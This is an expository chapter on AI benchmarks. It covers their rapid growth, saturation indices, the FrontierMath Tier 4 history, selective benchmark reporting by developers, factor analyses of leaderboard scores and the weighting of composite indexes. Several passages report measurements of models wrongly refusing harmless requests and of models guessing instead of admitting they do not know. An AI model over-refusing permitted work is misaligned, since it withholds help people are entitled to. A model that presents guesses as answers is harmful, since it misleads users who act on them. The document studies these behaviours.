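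More rankings also give developers more chances to find a favorable one. HUMAINE's 22 groups and five questions could produce 110 rankings, and a developer whose model came first in one of them by luck could advertise that result. A single ranking chosen in advance is harder to exploit this way.

These arguments are weakest when a large group has clearly different tastes and a bad answer would be seriously harmful. The 55% figure also comes from ordinary chat requests and measures which answer people liked, so it is weak evidence of how much a patient would be harmed by following advice meant for someone else.

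A leaderboard that publishes one overall ranking can also release its votes with group labels, as HUMAINE does. Readers can then recalculate the ranking for their own mix of users. A publisher whose staff are 20% programmers and 80% novelists would put g = 0.2 into the formula above, find that X wins 40% of votes, and choose Y, even if the public leaderboard had X 70 points ahead.

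## Why the number of benchmarks keeps growing

Recalculating a ranking for an organization's own users only works if the test includes tasks relevant to them. A law firm learns little from votes on poems and code, however it weights them. The usual response is to build another benchmark, and researchers now publish more than twenty a day.

### How many benchmarks are there?

Nobody has a complete count of AI benchmarks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) gives the best scholarly estimate, based on a search of 1.15 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. Between January 2022 and August 2026, 14,767 of those papers introduced or substantially updated a test for language models or for systems built around them.

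| Year | Papers, full year | Papers, January to August |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 | 69 |
| 2023 | 861 | 376 |
| 2024 | 2,735 | 1,683 |
| 2025 | 5,277 | 3,284 |
| 2026 | not yet complete | 5,734 |

Wang included any reusable set of tasks with a way to score them, as well as simulated environments and programs that generate tasks. Papers that only applied existing tests or released training data didn't count. The total counts papers, so a benchmark and its later update can appear twice. Software excluded about 85% of papers before a language model read any abstracts, so the screening probably missed some that qualified. In a check of 100 papers on the final list, 99 belonged there.

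AI research as a whole has grown, but the number of benchmark papers has grown faster. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers a sample of papers from 22 conferences. Benchmark papers rose from about 10% of that sample in 2022 to 18% in 2025, though the data include only part of 2025.

Most of these tests get little attention. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) covers only prominent benchmarks. It includes all those in two public indices, those from award-winning or specially featured papers at six leading conferences since 2023, and those that at least two of five AI labs report for their main models. The total was 522, or one for every 28 papers on Wang's list.

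Growth also differs between fields. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks and classes only seven as popular. The number of new benchmarks roughly quadrupled in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. The catalogue attributes the fall to the field beginning to improve its existing tests instead of adding more. Part of the fall could also be due to the time it takes for recent papers to be added to a catalogue.

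### How a test wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. For Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the important question is whether the gap between the best models is larger than luck would produce. They took the best score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

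saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, or how much the gap would typically vary if the benchmark's author had drawn different items of the same kind. The index is 1 if the five models tie and about 0.02 if the gap is twice the standard error.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. This figure depends heavily on how they estimated the variation in scores due to chance. The standard error normally shrinks as the number of items, n, grows, but they replaced n with its square root so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and the top five models score between 88% and 90%. By the usual formula, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so the best model is clearly better than the fifth. With the square root, the test counts as having only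 100 items, and the saturation index is 0.82. The usual formula would give every benchmark a lower index, so 29 out of 60 is best read as an upper estimate. The order of the benchmarks is more dependable, since it hardly changed when Akhtar and colleagues used the full n.

The index also does not account for how high the scores are, so it would be high even if five models all scored 20% on a very hard test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a better generation of models could make such a test useful again.

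Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than tests of similar age written by crowd workers. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show that secrecy is useless.

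If a test is valid, saturation means that models can now do the task. But a developer who wants to know whether the next model is better needs a harder test, and often the quickest way to get one is to modify the old one. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, offered four answers to each question. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, added six plausible wrong answers, which lowered the expected score for guessing from 25% to 10%, and included more college-level problems.

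### The life of FrontierMath Tier 4

The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because tests like GSM8K could no longer separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought models might need several years to solve the hardest tier. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a history of the benchmark in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how fast the models' scores rose. Epoch added a fourth tier in July 2025.

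Tier 4 had 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent up to several weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program could check. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. At launch, models had solved three in total across all their attempts.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
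|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

Luck affects scores a good deal when a benchmark has so few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, but that together they solved eight different ones.

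OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that it couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

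Errors in the problems turned out to matter more. After OpenAI found more mistakes than expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to search for suspect problems and asked mathematicians to check each one. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed seven, leaving 43. If all 19 had wrong reference answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 62% on the original test. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may therefore come from the revision rather than from better models.

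GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 problems that are still unpublished. It also solved the only one that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Tier 4 can still separate Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 of the 41, but a model much better than Astra could beat it by only one problem.

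Epoch already had a harder test. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*; Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. That total includes solutions found outside the benchmark's rules, so it isn't any model's score. But later models may learn the public proofs in training, so a fair comparison has to leave those problems out, which shrinks the test even if no model has come close to a full score.

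### Repairs that add another version

Like FrontierMath, many benchmarks need repair. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Fixing a benchmark usually adds a new version to the list without removing the old one, because earlier papers and announcements still include scores from the original. Readers then have to check which version a score refers to.

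Developers may also keep using a test with known faults. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions on academic subjects. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of them. Developers kept citing the benchmark in their announcements, and over 60% of its mentions that year came after the review.

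### New abilities, professions and languages

Testing whether a model can use a web browser or correct its own program after seeing it fail requires a new kind of benchmark, because questions with reference answers can't measure these abilities. Wang gives the example of Asuka-Bench, which has 50 web-development tasks in which an agent builds a site, receives feedback from a browser check, and revises its work. The number of papers that test agents rose from 152 in the first eight months of 2024 to 1,624 in the same months of 2026, or from 9% to 28% of the total. Older formats are still in use, and about 95% of the papers include a fixed set of tasks or starting points.

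Tests for specific professions have also multiplied. Over the same period, the number of papers with medical tests rose from 174 to 736, those with finance and business tests from 102 to 667, and those with cybersecurity tests from 51 to 388. General tests also became more common, although their share fell from 47% to 39%.

Even tests of professional work tend to leave out workplace conditions. Barres and colleagues describe a human resources employee who has to establish when some staff officially joined the company after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential. The researchers checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six such conditions, including scattered information and limits on who may decide. Only 23% claimed to include any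 of them, and work with colleagues was nearly absent. The share is rising, from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 for 2026. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, so they have a commercial interest in the case for more tests of work. The study's figures also rely on a language model's reading of each paper. Still, the gap they describe is consistent with GDPval's self-contained tasks.

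Language coverage has grown less. Of the 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, 165 are in English only, and Wang found no steady move away from English. One cheap way to cover more languages is to translate an existing benchmark, as was done with MMLU's test questions to make MMMLU. A translated benchmark shows whether a model can answer in another language, but its questions were still chosen for English speakers.

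### What authors and companies gain

Researchers need publications, and those who publish a benchmark will be cited by the people who use it. Benchmarks probably also take less work to make than they used to. A generative model produced some of the test material in about half of the 2026 papers in Wang's study. Scoring by language models rose from 26% of papers in early 2024 to 40% two years later, while direct scoring by people fell from 10% to 5%. Wang asks whether tests made and graded by models provide independent evidence or repeat the models' own blind spots.

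When researchers gain more from making a benchmark than from sharing one, benchmarks can multiply, as they have for geospatial foundation models, which learn from satellite images and similar data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found 401 different benchmarks. The number that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Some of these may have filled a real need, since a test of flood mapping can't measure how well a model counts trees. But 35% of the papers used none of the ten most common benchmarks, so readers can't easily compare their models with others.

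Companies also benefit from having more benchmarks. A developer wants to show where its new model leads, and each extra test or ranking gives the model another chance to lead by luck. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will come out ahead on about ten, and each developer can announce those wins.

### Which benchmarks developers announce

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides the fullest account of these choices. It covers the announcements for 139 models that 11 major developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, released in 2025. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks in total, but for 27 of the models they mentioned none.

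Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements, while the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

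Counting each benchmark once makes the announcements look more fragmented than a reader would find them, because each of the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once gets the same weight as AIME 2025, which appeared in nearly half of the announcements. A more direct measure of fragmentation would be how many benchmarks two rival models released at about the same time have in common.

Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". The reasoning label isn't false, because writing a program takes reasoning, but a buyer who compares two models' "reasoning" scores may be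 comparing a coding test with a science test.

Five tests of general knowledge were especially popular, and 74.5% of announcements included at least one of them. They are less general than the name suggests. GPQA Diamond contains only chemistry, physics and biology, and 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are mathematics. Someone who wants help with history or law would learn little from a model's score on either.

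A growing share of the people who write these benchmarks work in industry. They make up 43.9% of authors overall and 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, while the share from universities falls from 39.0% to 33.0%. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements have become "narrative devices" that serve marketing as much as science. They have strong evidence that developers present benchmarks selectively and inconsistently, but weaker evidence about why, because a developer may also pick a new test when the old one is saturated. About 72% of the benchmarks were less than three years old, which is consistent with either marketing or saturation.

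The study covers only one year, and a single researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, although all three discussed the difficult cases. A more important limit is that it covers only press releases and company blogs, leaving out research papers and model cards, where developers describe a model's testing and risks in more detail. This omission matters most for the finding that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety. Developers usually report such tests in model cards, so the finding shows only what companies choose to advertise, not what they test.

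The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. OpenAI's announcement led with near-perfect results, including 100% on a test called ExploitBench. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on all the leading models. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's index for coding agents, Astra scored two points higher than its predecessor. OpenAI's figures could all be correct and still lead a buyer to overestimate the improvement across ordinary tasks.

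### Wider coverage or less comparison?

As the number of benchmarks grows, developers' results become harder to compare because they have fewer tests in common. If two developers each pick ten tests at random from a list of 20, they will share five on average. If the list has 200, the average is half a test. Developers favour well-known tests, so the real overlap is greater, but it still shrinks as the list grows.

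The case for adding benchmarks is that, for many people, a short list of shared tests measures the wrong things. In the first eight months of 2022, Wang's first year, five papers with medical tests and one on cybersecurity appeared. A hospital could have compared every model on the same general benchmarks and still known little about how well any of them handled patients' questions. When no existing test covers a need, adding one doesn't take away any useful comparison.

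More benchmarks don't guarantee wider coverage. Tests with different names may measure much the same thing, and authors often abandon the benchmarks they build. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* classed the code for 137 of its 195 benchmarks as stale. The geospatial papers suggest that the most wasteful benchmark is one that does the same job as an established test and is used once, by its own authors. Their models would be easier to judge if they had also reported results on the established test.

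That remedy would work more generally, because a developer can add a specialised test without dropping the common ones. Independent testers already offset some of the developers' selectiveness by running the same benchmarks on every model. The testers then choose what to test, so a buyer has to check whether those benchmarks resemble the work the model will be used for.

New public benchmarks will probably never cover the full variety of users. Twenty professions, ten languages and five levels of expertise make 1,000 combinations, without counting the different purposes an answer might serve. A test for each combination would need its own items and graders, and the leading models might saturate many of these tests within two years. This is one reason some organisations write tests for their own use.

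## Whether different benchmarks measure different things

A hospital comparing models might run separate tests of medical knowledge, reasoning and safety to learn three different things about each model. If all three tests rank the models in the same order, the hospital could have run just one and saved the cost of the other two. Researchers can measure how much tests overlap by giving many models the same benchmarks and comparing the results.

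### Correlations and factors

Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Declining harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 95 |
| D | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The maths and coding tests rank the models almost identically, with only A and B swapping places. Spearman's correlation puts a number on this. It uses the difference d between each model's two ranks, and for n models it is

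correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between maths and coding is 0.9 (Σd² = 2). Declining harmful requests has a correlation of −0.1 with maths and −0.2 with coding, but with only five models, neither can be distinguished from no correlation.

Factor analysis is a method for working out whether a few hidden quantities, called factors, could produce all the correlations in a table. It starts by putting every test on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single factor, it then assumes that

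score of model i on test j = λ_j × f_i + e_ij

Here f_i is the model's level on the factor, λ_j is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and e_ij is whatever is specific to that model on that test. If these specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for maths and coding give a correlation of 0.90, and a loading of −0.15 for the third test gives −0.14 with each of the others. One factor therefore reproduces this table well, but a model's level on it would barely help predict whether the model declines harmful requests.

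A strong factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Among children of all ages, shoe size and vocabulary are highly correlated because both increase as children grow up. Among eight-year-olds alone, the correlation would nearly vanish. Release date may play a similar role among AI models, since newer ones tend to do better at almost everything.

### One strong factor in twelve benchmarks

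Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, looked for factors in Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons). Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, are meant to resemble paid work, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measure anything that ordinary tests don't. The main results rest on the 96 configurations with complete scores, because few models had been tested on all of the newer benchmarks.

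Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors there were, Zhu compared the table with tables of random numbers of the same size. The strongest pattern in the real data accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve tests, far more than the 1.79 that random tables rarely exceed. The second strongest accounted for 0.91, less than random tables often produce. By this rule there is one factor, and the tests of paid work don't form a second.

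Among the earlier studies Zhu cites, one found three factors in the scores of 29 models, and another, using a different rule for when to stop counting, found eight in the scores of 60. The number of factors is partly the analyst's choice, so "one" is best read as "one that clearly stands out".

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' levels on this factor. Zhu then subtracted from every score the part that a straight-line trend over time would predict, and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the first factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of 15 points would confirm the role of release date, and reported the 14.9-point fall as a miss. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty, because the data are compatible with anything from a 33-point fall to a small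 rise. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, just as correcting vocabulary scores for age would hide the fact that older children know more words.

With the trend removed and three factors fitted, all four tests of paid work depended mainly on the same factor. This is weak evidence for a separate ability to do paid work, because other kinds of tests also depended on that factor. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than two of the four tests of paid work. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82. The third factor almost entirely reflected CritPt, a set of physics problems, which had a loading of 0.99.

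### Why three factors predicted scores better than one average

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. Predictions based only on the average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden paid-work scores, and predictions based on three factors explained 81%. The typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, a small improvement but unlikely to be due to chance.

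This is consistent with the finding of a single factor. A pattern counts as a second factor only if it is stronger than the patterns in random tables, which is hard to achieve with only 96 rows. A much weaker pattern can still improve a prediction slightly.

A linear prediction from three factors is a weighted sum of the eleven other scores, while the average weights all eleven equally. The gain Zhu found from using three factors therefore means that some tests should count more than others in predicting a particular score. Terminal-Bench Hard, for instance, should be a good guide to Terminal-Bench v2.1, since both test work at a computer's command line. Zhu kept such closely related tests among the predictors, and acknowledges that hiding all four paid-work tests at once would be a stricter test. Three factors also helped slightly more with the other eight benchmarks than with these four,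 so the gain isn't specific to paid-work tests.

The gain appeared only with linear methods. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first factor is above 0.5, and uses each group's average score as the prediction for the models in it. With these methods, three factors predicted much worse than the plain average did.

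This is probably because tree methods approximate sums poorly. If a hidden score is roughly a weighted sum of three factors, a linear method only has to estimate three weights. A tree splits the models on one factor at a time, so it has to approximate a smooth slope with steps, and 96 models are too few to support many steps. The plain average already combines the factors, so a tree that uses it has only one variable to split. The tree methods also did worse than the linear ones when both used the average alone. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the extra factors contain nothing useful, although a gain that depends on the choice of method is not a strong basis for further conclusions.

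### Abilities that blur together and safety tests that disagree

All twelve of Zhu's benchmarks test what a model can do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also tested how models behave. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended heavily on how the model formatted its answer, and analysed the other 48.

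Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by the concept each benchmark's authors said it measured, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". If the labels are right, tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and tests of different concepts should agree less. Psychologists call the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity.

The capability tests did well on the first count and badly on the second. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as much as they did with each other, and only summarisation was clearly different. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would get right, first assuming that the model had one ability for both benchmarks and then that it had a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer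 was ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance less when a reasoning test was paired with a knowledge test (1.1 percentage points) than when two reasoning tests were paired (1.6 points).

Safety tests with the same label often disagreed. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near zero or below it. A hospital that picked one test of bias could rank models quite differently from a hospital that picked another. A word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated kinds of behaviour, so Desai and colleagues warn against concluding that the tests are badly made. Either way, a hospital can't tell from the label alone which kind of behaviour a test covers.

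The clearest opposition was between refusal and over-refusal tests, where models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Using separate abilities also improved the item predictions most for this pair, by 6.2 points.

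Averaging the refusal and over-refusal scores would mislead many buyers. A cautious model that scores 95 on refusal and 60 on over-refusal averages 77.5, and so does a permissive model that scores 60 and 95. A school would probably want the cautious model, while a security firm that routinely asks about attacks would find it frustrating.

### When the format matters more than the subject

Two tests can also agree because of how they collect and grade answers. Desai and colleagues found that the multiple-choice version of SGBench, which tests refusal, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text answers. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When they divided the tests only by whether they used model judges, format explained even more of the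 agreement, and sharing a concept no longer helped predict it.

The effect of grading by a model is hard to separate completely from the effect of testing refusal, because most tests with model judges are probably also tests of refusal. The grading may still matter in its own right, since free-text tests scored by exact matching weren't clearly distinct from multiple-choice tests. Writing an answer instead of picking a letter therefore can't be the whole reason that model-graded tests stand apart. Model judges may favor similar kinds of answers, or the tests that need them may reward longer and more careful writing.

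Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in bias tests. A single benchmark's gender questions agreed with its race questions more than two different benchmarks of gender bias agreed with each other. If "gender bias" is one thing, the two gender bias benchmarks should agree more closely.

They also examined BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may do so because of a stereotype about men, or just because of poor reading comprehension. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15.

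A new model's higher accuracy on BBQ may therefore have nothing to do with work on bias. BBQ could still measure bias, because better reasoning could help stop a model from falling back on stereotypes. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, which companies report less often than accuracy.

DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model a list of facts about a person, including race and gender, and the model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores worse the more its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues point out that a model that knows more about real inequality may show larger gaps and so look less fair. This would explain why scores on this test tend to fall as scores on knowledge tests rise.

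### Strong models, weak models and close rivals

Zhu's high correlations are compatible with the disagreements in the study by Desai and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from what they tested, since a model's willingness to refuse a request isn't a measure of its capability. The rest depends on which models a buyer is comparing.

Suppose a score on any test is the sum of a model's general strength and a part specific to that test. Across a whole leaderboard, strength might have a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific parts 10 points each. The correlation between two tests would then be

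20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

which is close to what Zhu found. Among a few leading models, strength might have a standard deviation of only 5 points. If the specific parts vary as much as before, the correlation is

5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

The same tests give consistent results about which models are strong and which are weak, but conflicting results about which strong model is best. Buyers usually have to choose among strong models, because few are choosing between a current model and one from three years ago. For a related reason, Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which holds the general trend fixed.

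Leading models can match on one ability and differ on another, even when the two abilities are hard to distinguish across a whole leaderboard. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right. On the knowledge questions, Claude got 58% and Astra 50%, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 500 questions.

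### Models that guess and models that admit they don't know

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark made by Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 factual questions and lets a model say that it doesn't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate", or more plainly its guess rate, is how often a model guessed instead of saying that it didn't know, out of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index in September. They were also nearly level on AA-Omniscience, where the overall score takes off marks for wrong answers. Astra scored 43 and Argon 42. But Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 51%, while Argon answered 50% correctly and had a guess rate of 15%. Out of 1,000 questions, that works out at roughly the following:

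| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds 1 to a model's score and each wrong one subtracts c, Astra scores 630 − 189c and Argon 500 − 75c. Astra is the better choice when c is below about 1.1, and Argon when it is above. Someone practising for a pub quiz loses little from a wrong guess, so Astra suits them better. A pharmacist's assistant who might act on a wrong dose is better off with Argon, even though Astra knows enough to answer 130 more questions correctly.

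Leading models still differ this much. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October guess rates of 4% for Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, measured after the company had revised the questions. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, but its score on a separate index for coding agents hadn't changed. A buyer who upgraded because of the five points might have ended up with a less reliable model that was no better at coding.

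Zhu's data couldn't have revealed such differences in guessing, because they contained only the overall score for AA-Omniscience.

### How the Intelligence Index combines nine tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, calculated as a weighted average of a model's scores on several benchmarks:

index = Σ w_j × s_j

where s_j is the model's score on test j and w_j is the test's weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the current version, which gives each of four categories a quarter of the total.

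| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for correct answers and 5% for not guessing. The 46-point difference between the guess rates of Argon and GPT-6 Astra in October was therefore worth 2.3 points on the index. The rise in guess rate from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra lowered the index score by less than half a point. The new model's gains on other parts of the index easily offset this.

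A test's influence on the index depends on how its scores are scaled as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces a chess-style rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 5 points on that test and 0.75 on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the test's influence without changing its published weight of 15%.

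A test also has more influence on an index when models' scores on it are far apart. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed GPT-6 Astra by 25 points on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 13% against Astra's 63%. That test has a weight of 15%, so the 50-point difference accounted for 7.5 of the 25 points, or 30% of the gap.

The Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to office projects, programming, scientific research and general knowledge, though few people divide their work evenly among the four. The index is still not arbitrary, because Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and readers can see how much each category contributes to the total. It also acknowledges that the index may not apply to every use, and it tests other languages and visual reasoning separately.

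### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose model P scores 80 on a coding test and 60 on a writing test, and model Q scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, Q wins by 71 to 70. If coding counts for 60% and writing for 40%, P wins by 72 to 70.8. The two tie when coding counts for about 55%, so a reader who cares slightly more about coding than writing can't rely on the equal-weight ranking.

If P were better than Q at both tests, it would rank higher under any weights. Weights affect the order only when the models have different strengths, as is usual near the top of a leaderboard. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out in October, Artificial Analysis noted that no model led all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led three, and five other models led the rest. One of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind Claude on the overall index but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A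 team whose work resembles that test would have missed Kimi if it had looked only at the overall score.

Changing the tests has the same effect as changing the weights, because a test outside the index has a weight of zero. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis published a score of 61 for GPT-6 Astra. The next day, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf to the index and dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra's score was 53 by the end of September and 57 with version 5 in late October.

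The change of tests also shifted other models' relative scores, by different amounts. Argon had tied with Astra in September but was seven points behind it in version 5. Claude Fable 5.1 had been five points ahead of Astra on 3 September, but in version 5 Astra came second and Fable 5.1 wasn't in the top three. Fable's earlier score came from a set-up with a fallback, so the new tests may not be the only reason. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model (one that people can download and run themselves), although its developer hadn't yet released the weights. By that classification, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the change to version 5. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader.

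Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for the changes, such as saturation and the risk of cheating on public tests. Still, anyone choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 by overall score would have had a clear answer in early September and the opposite answer eight weeks later.

Publishing the component scores alongside the total takes no extra work and solves much of the problem. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Someone who wants help with office documents would care about the knowledge work score, and a laboratory would care about the science score.

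Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each kind of task comes up in the field. The finance and accounting index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30% and business knowledge questions from AA-Omniscience 25%. This is clearly better for an accountant than a general index, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. A bookkeeper may sort hundreds of receipts for every tax return, but a mistake in the return could cost far more than a mislabelled receipt.

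### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no weights chosen by hand. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that, as Zhu notes, placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

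C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

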